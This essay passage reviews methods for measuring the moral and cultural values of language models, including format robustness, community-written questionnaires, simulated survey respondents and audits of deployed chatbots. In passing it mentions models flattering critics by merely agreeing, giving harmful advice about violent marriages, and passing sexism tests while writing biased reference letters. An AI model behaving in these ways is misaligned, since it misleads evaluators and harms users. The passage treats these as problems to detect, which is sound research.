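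Preregistration stops researchers from choosing the most striking comparison after they have seen the results. Because Powdthavee registered his plan, readers can tell that he decided to leave out Chinese after registering it. But preregistration doesn't help if the questionnaire measures the wrong thing. Before publishing, researchers can also test whether their findings hold when, for example, they rename the answer options. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that even very subtle changes to these labels can alter conclusions about a model's moral preferences.

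Varying the format shows which results depend on it, but averaging over formats can hide a problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates a model's moral judgement from several other influences on a yes-or-no answer, including the word "yes", its position and its label. If a model is biased towards "yes" and equally biased towards whichever option comes second, the two biases cancel out whenever "yes" comes first, and the model looks unbiased. Varying each feature independently lets a researcher estimate each bias. In the models tested, the largest hidden bias occurred where a balanced test showed the least bias.

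A profile may also measure something other than morality. *Value Entanglement* (2026) checks for this with 17 actions, ranging from very immoral to very moral, each written in four versions with different numbers of grammatical mistakes. People can easily separate the morality of an action from the grammar of the sentence describing it. If a model's moral ratings fall as the mistakes increase, a poor translation could make its values look different in another language.

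Human baselines work best when people and models do the same task. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), people and models sorted the same 140 statements about values. In this kind of sorting task, respondents have to place some statements above others, so they can't agree with everything, as models often do on rating scales.

Johnson recommends reporting the whole distribution of answers, because an average can hide divisions within a community. Johnson's benchmark compares the probability a model gives each answer with the share of people who chose it, and averages over paraphrases of each question. This comparison doesn't show which opinions tend to go together, so a researcher would also need to compare patterns across questions, as Libovický did.

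None of these methods shows whether a model understands what a norm means to the people who follow it. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) proposes testing how models interpret literature. In a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen, an elderly woman arrives in Copenhagen as if entering the "new Jerusalem" of the Bible. One reader might connect the phrase with her approaching death, and another might find it gently comic. Literary scholars can prefer different readings and still agree on which ones the text supports. They can also criticise a model's reading and see whether the reading improves or the model merely agrees with them.

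The same approach could work for norms. Members of a community might disagree about whether a son should pay for his father's nurse, yet agree that a model's explanation of the dispute is well informed. Hershcovich and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to establish whether experts can judge this reliably. The method is also slow, so it would suit a study of a few important norms better than a comparison of 60 countries.

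### Letting a community choose the questions

A questionnaire written in one culture may miss what matters most to people in another. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants answered only questions they rated at least 4 for importance in their culture, difference from other cultures, and how likely the situation was to arise in real life. They then said which values should take priority in that situation and wrote or chose a response.

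Participants' questionnaire profiles were only weakly related to the priorities they gave in particular situations, and these priorities could reverse from one topic to another. The four communities also differed in which situations they thought revealed their values. This is strong evidence against relying on abstract questionnaires alone, because these results come from people, so the way language models answer can't explain them.

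But the participants could choose only from questions that models had already filtered. GPT-5.2 removed those it classified as implausible or free of value conflicts, and a question was kept only if models gave different answers when they role-played different cultures. The participants would never have seen a conflict that no model identified. Asking for situations that set a culture apart also leaves out norms it shares with its neighbours, though these may be just as important to its members. A benchmark written within a community would have to let members propose the situations themselves.

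In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) would involve people even earlier. They separate deciding what a concept means from building an instrument to measure it, so that people without technical training can help debate the meaning. For example, villagers could argue about what counts as neglecting a parent before anyone writes a question about it.

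### Models as survey respondents

The claim that a model may stand in for a group has the most serious consequences when researchers replace survey respondents with simulated ones. Surveys are expensive, and a model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon.

The best-known defence of the practice is *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle and colleagues. They gave GPT-3 descriptions of real American survey respondents, including their age, race, ideology and party, and had it predict each person's vote. Its predictions correlated with the reported votes at 0.90 to 0.94 in three presidential elections. However, most Americans who identify with a party vote for it, so the party given in the description was often nearly enough to predict the vote. The match was much weaker for independents.

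Park and colleagues used much richer descriptions in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The simulated people reproduced the participants' answers to a major American survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This impressive result supports a narrower use than replacing respondents, since each participant still had to be interviewed.

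Critics object that simulations make members of a group seem more alike than they are. Yao and colleagues found that telling a model which culture to represent brought its answers closer to those of people from that culture, but the simulated people still varied too little and resembled some subgroups much more than others. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) similarly reports that, when giving moral advice, models matched people's judgements where people largely agreed but did not capture the range of opinion where they disagreed. The models also relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

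Flattening matters to pollsters because they want to know how far women differ from men, or whether a minority is growing. It would matter little if they needed only an average. If 30 per cent of a town's residents oppose a new mosque and nearly all of them live in one district, a simulation that puts opposition at 30 per cent in every district gets the average right but misses the likely conflict.

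A simulation is also hardest to check on questions that people haven't answered yet, which are the only ones where it saves money. Success on questions they have answered is good evidence about new ones if the two are similar and opinion has been stable, but it is poor evidence after a war or a change in the law, when a survey is most needed. Khan and colleagues also found that another country's real results were often more accurate than a simulation, which is a further reason for caution, though their models are now old.

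A sensible compromise is to use simulated respondents to find confusing questions before a survey begins. Researchers can also survey a small sample of real people to estimate the model's errors, but the sample needs to include enough members of any subgroup they want to report on.

### Who may say that a portrait is accurate?

If a model describes the moral views of Saudi men and a group of Saudi men rejects the description, it may still be correct. The men know much more about their own lives than a foreign researcher does, but most of the men in Bursztyn and colleagues' study underestimated other men's support for women working, so many might reject a correct figure for that support as too high.

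The best way to check a value profile depends on what it describes. An anonymous survey is better for measuring how many men privately approve of a norm. Members of the group have more authority on what they expect of one another, because those expectations partly make up the norm. They also know best what a rule means to them and which exceptions they would allow. A researcher still has to ask more than the most prominent members, since elders and daughters may describe the same norm about marriage very differently.

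A group's approval of how a model portrays its values also doesn't permit anyone to use the model in the group's place. A village might agree that a model describes its views on land sales perfectly and still insist on being asked before the government sells the land. Speaking for the villagers would require their authorisation and some way to hold the speaker to account.

### Checking what users are told

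For some purposes, the origin of a model's values hardly matters. If a chatbot tells people who ask about divorce to stay with violent husbands, its developer should want to know about it, regardless of whether the advice comes from a religious community's texts, a quirk of fine-tuning or a badly written rule. Johnson argues for this kind of descriptive evaluation, which records the values a model expresses in use without first deciding which values it should have.

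An audit of this kind needs evidence only for the two weakest claims in the table, but that evidence has to come from conditions like those users meet. The auditor should test the finished product with its standing instructions, in the languages people use and with the kinds of questions they ask. Jung and colleagues' results are a warning against relying on a questionnaire, because a model that rejects every sexist statement in a test may still write weaker reference letters for women. An auditor checking for this bias should read many such letters.
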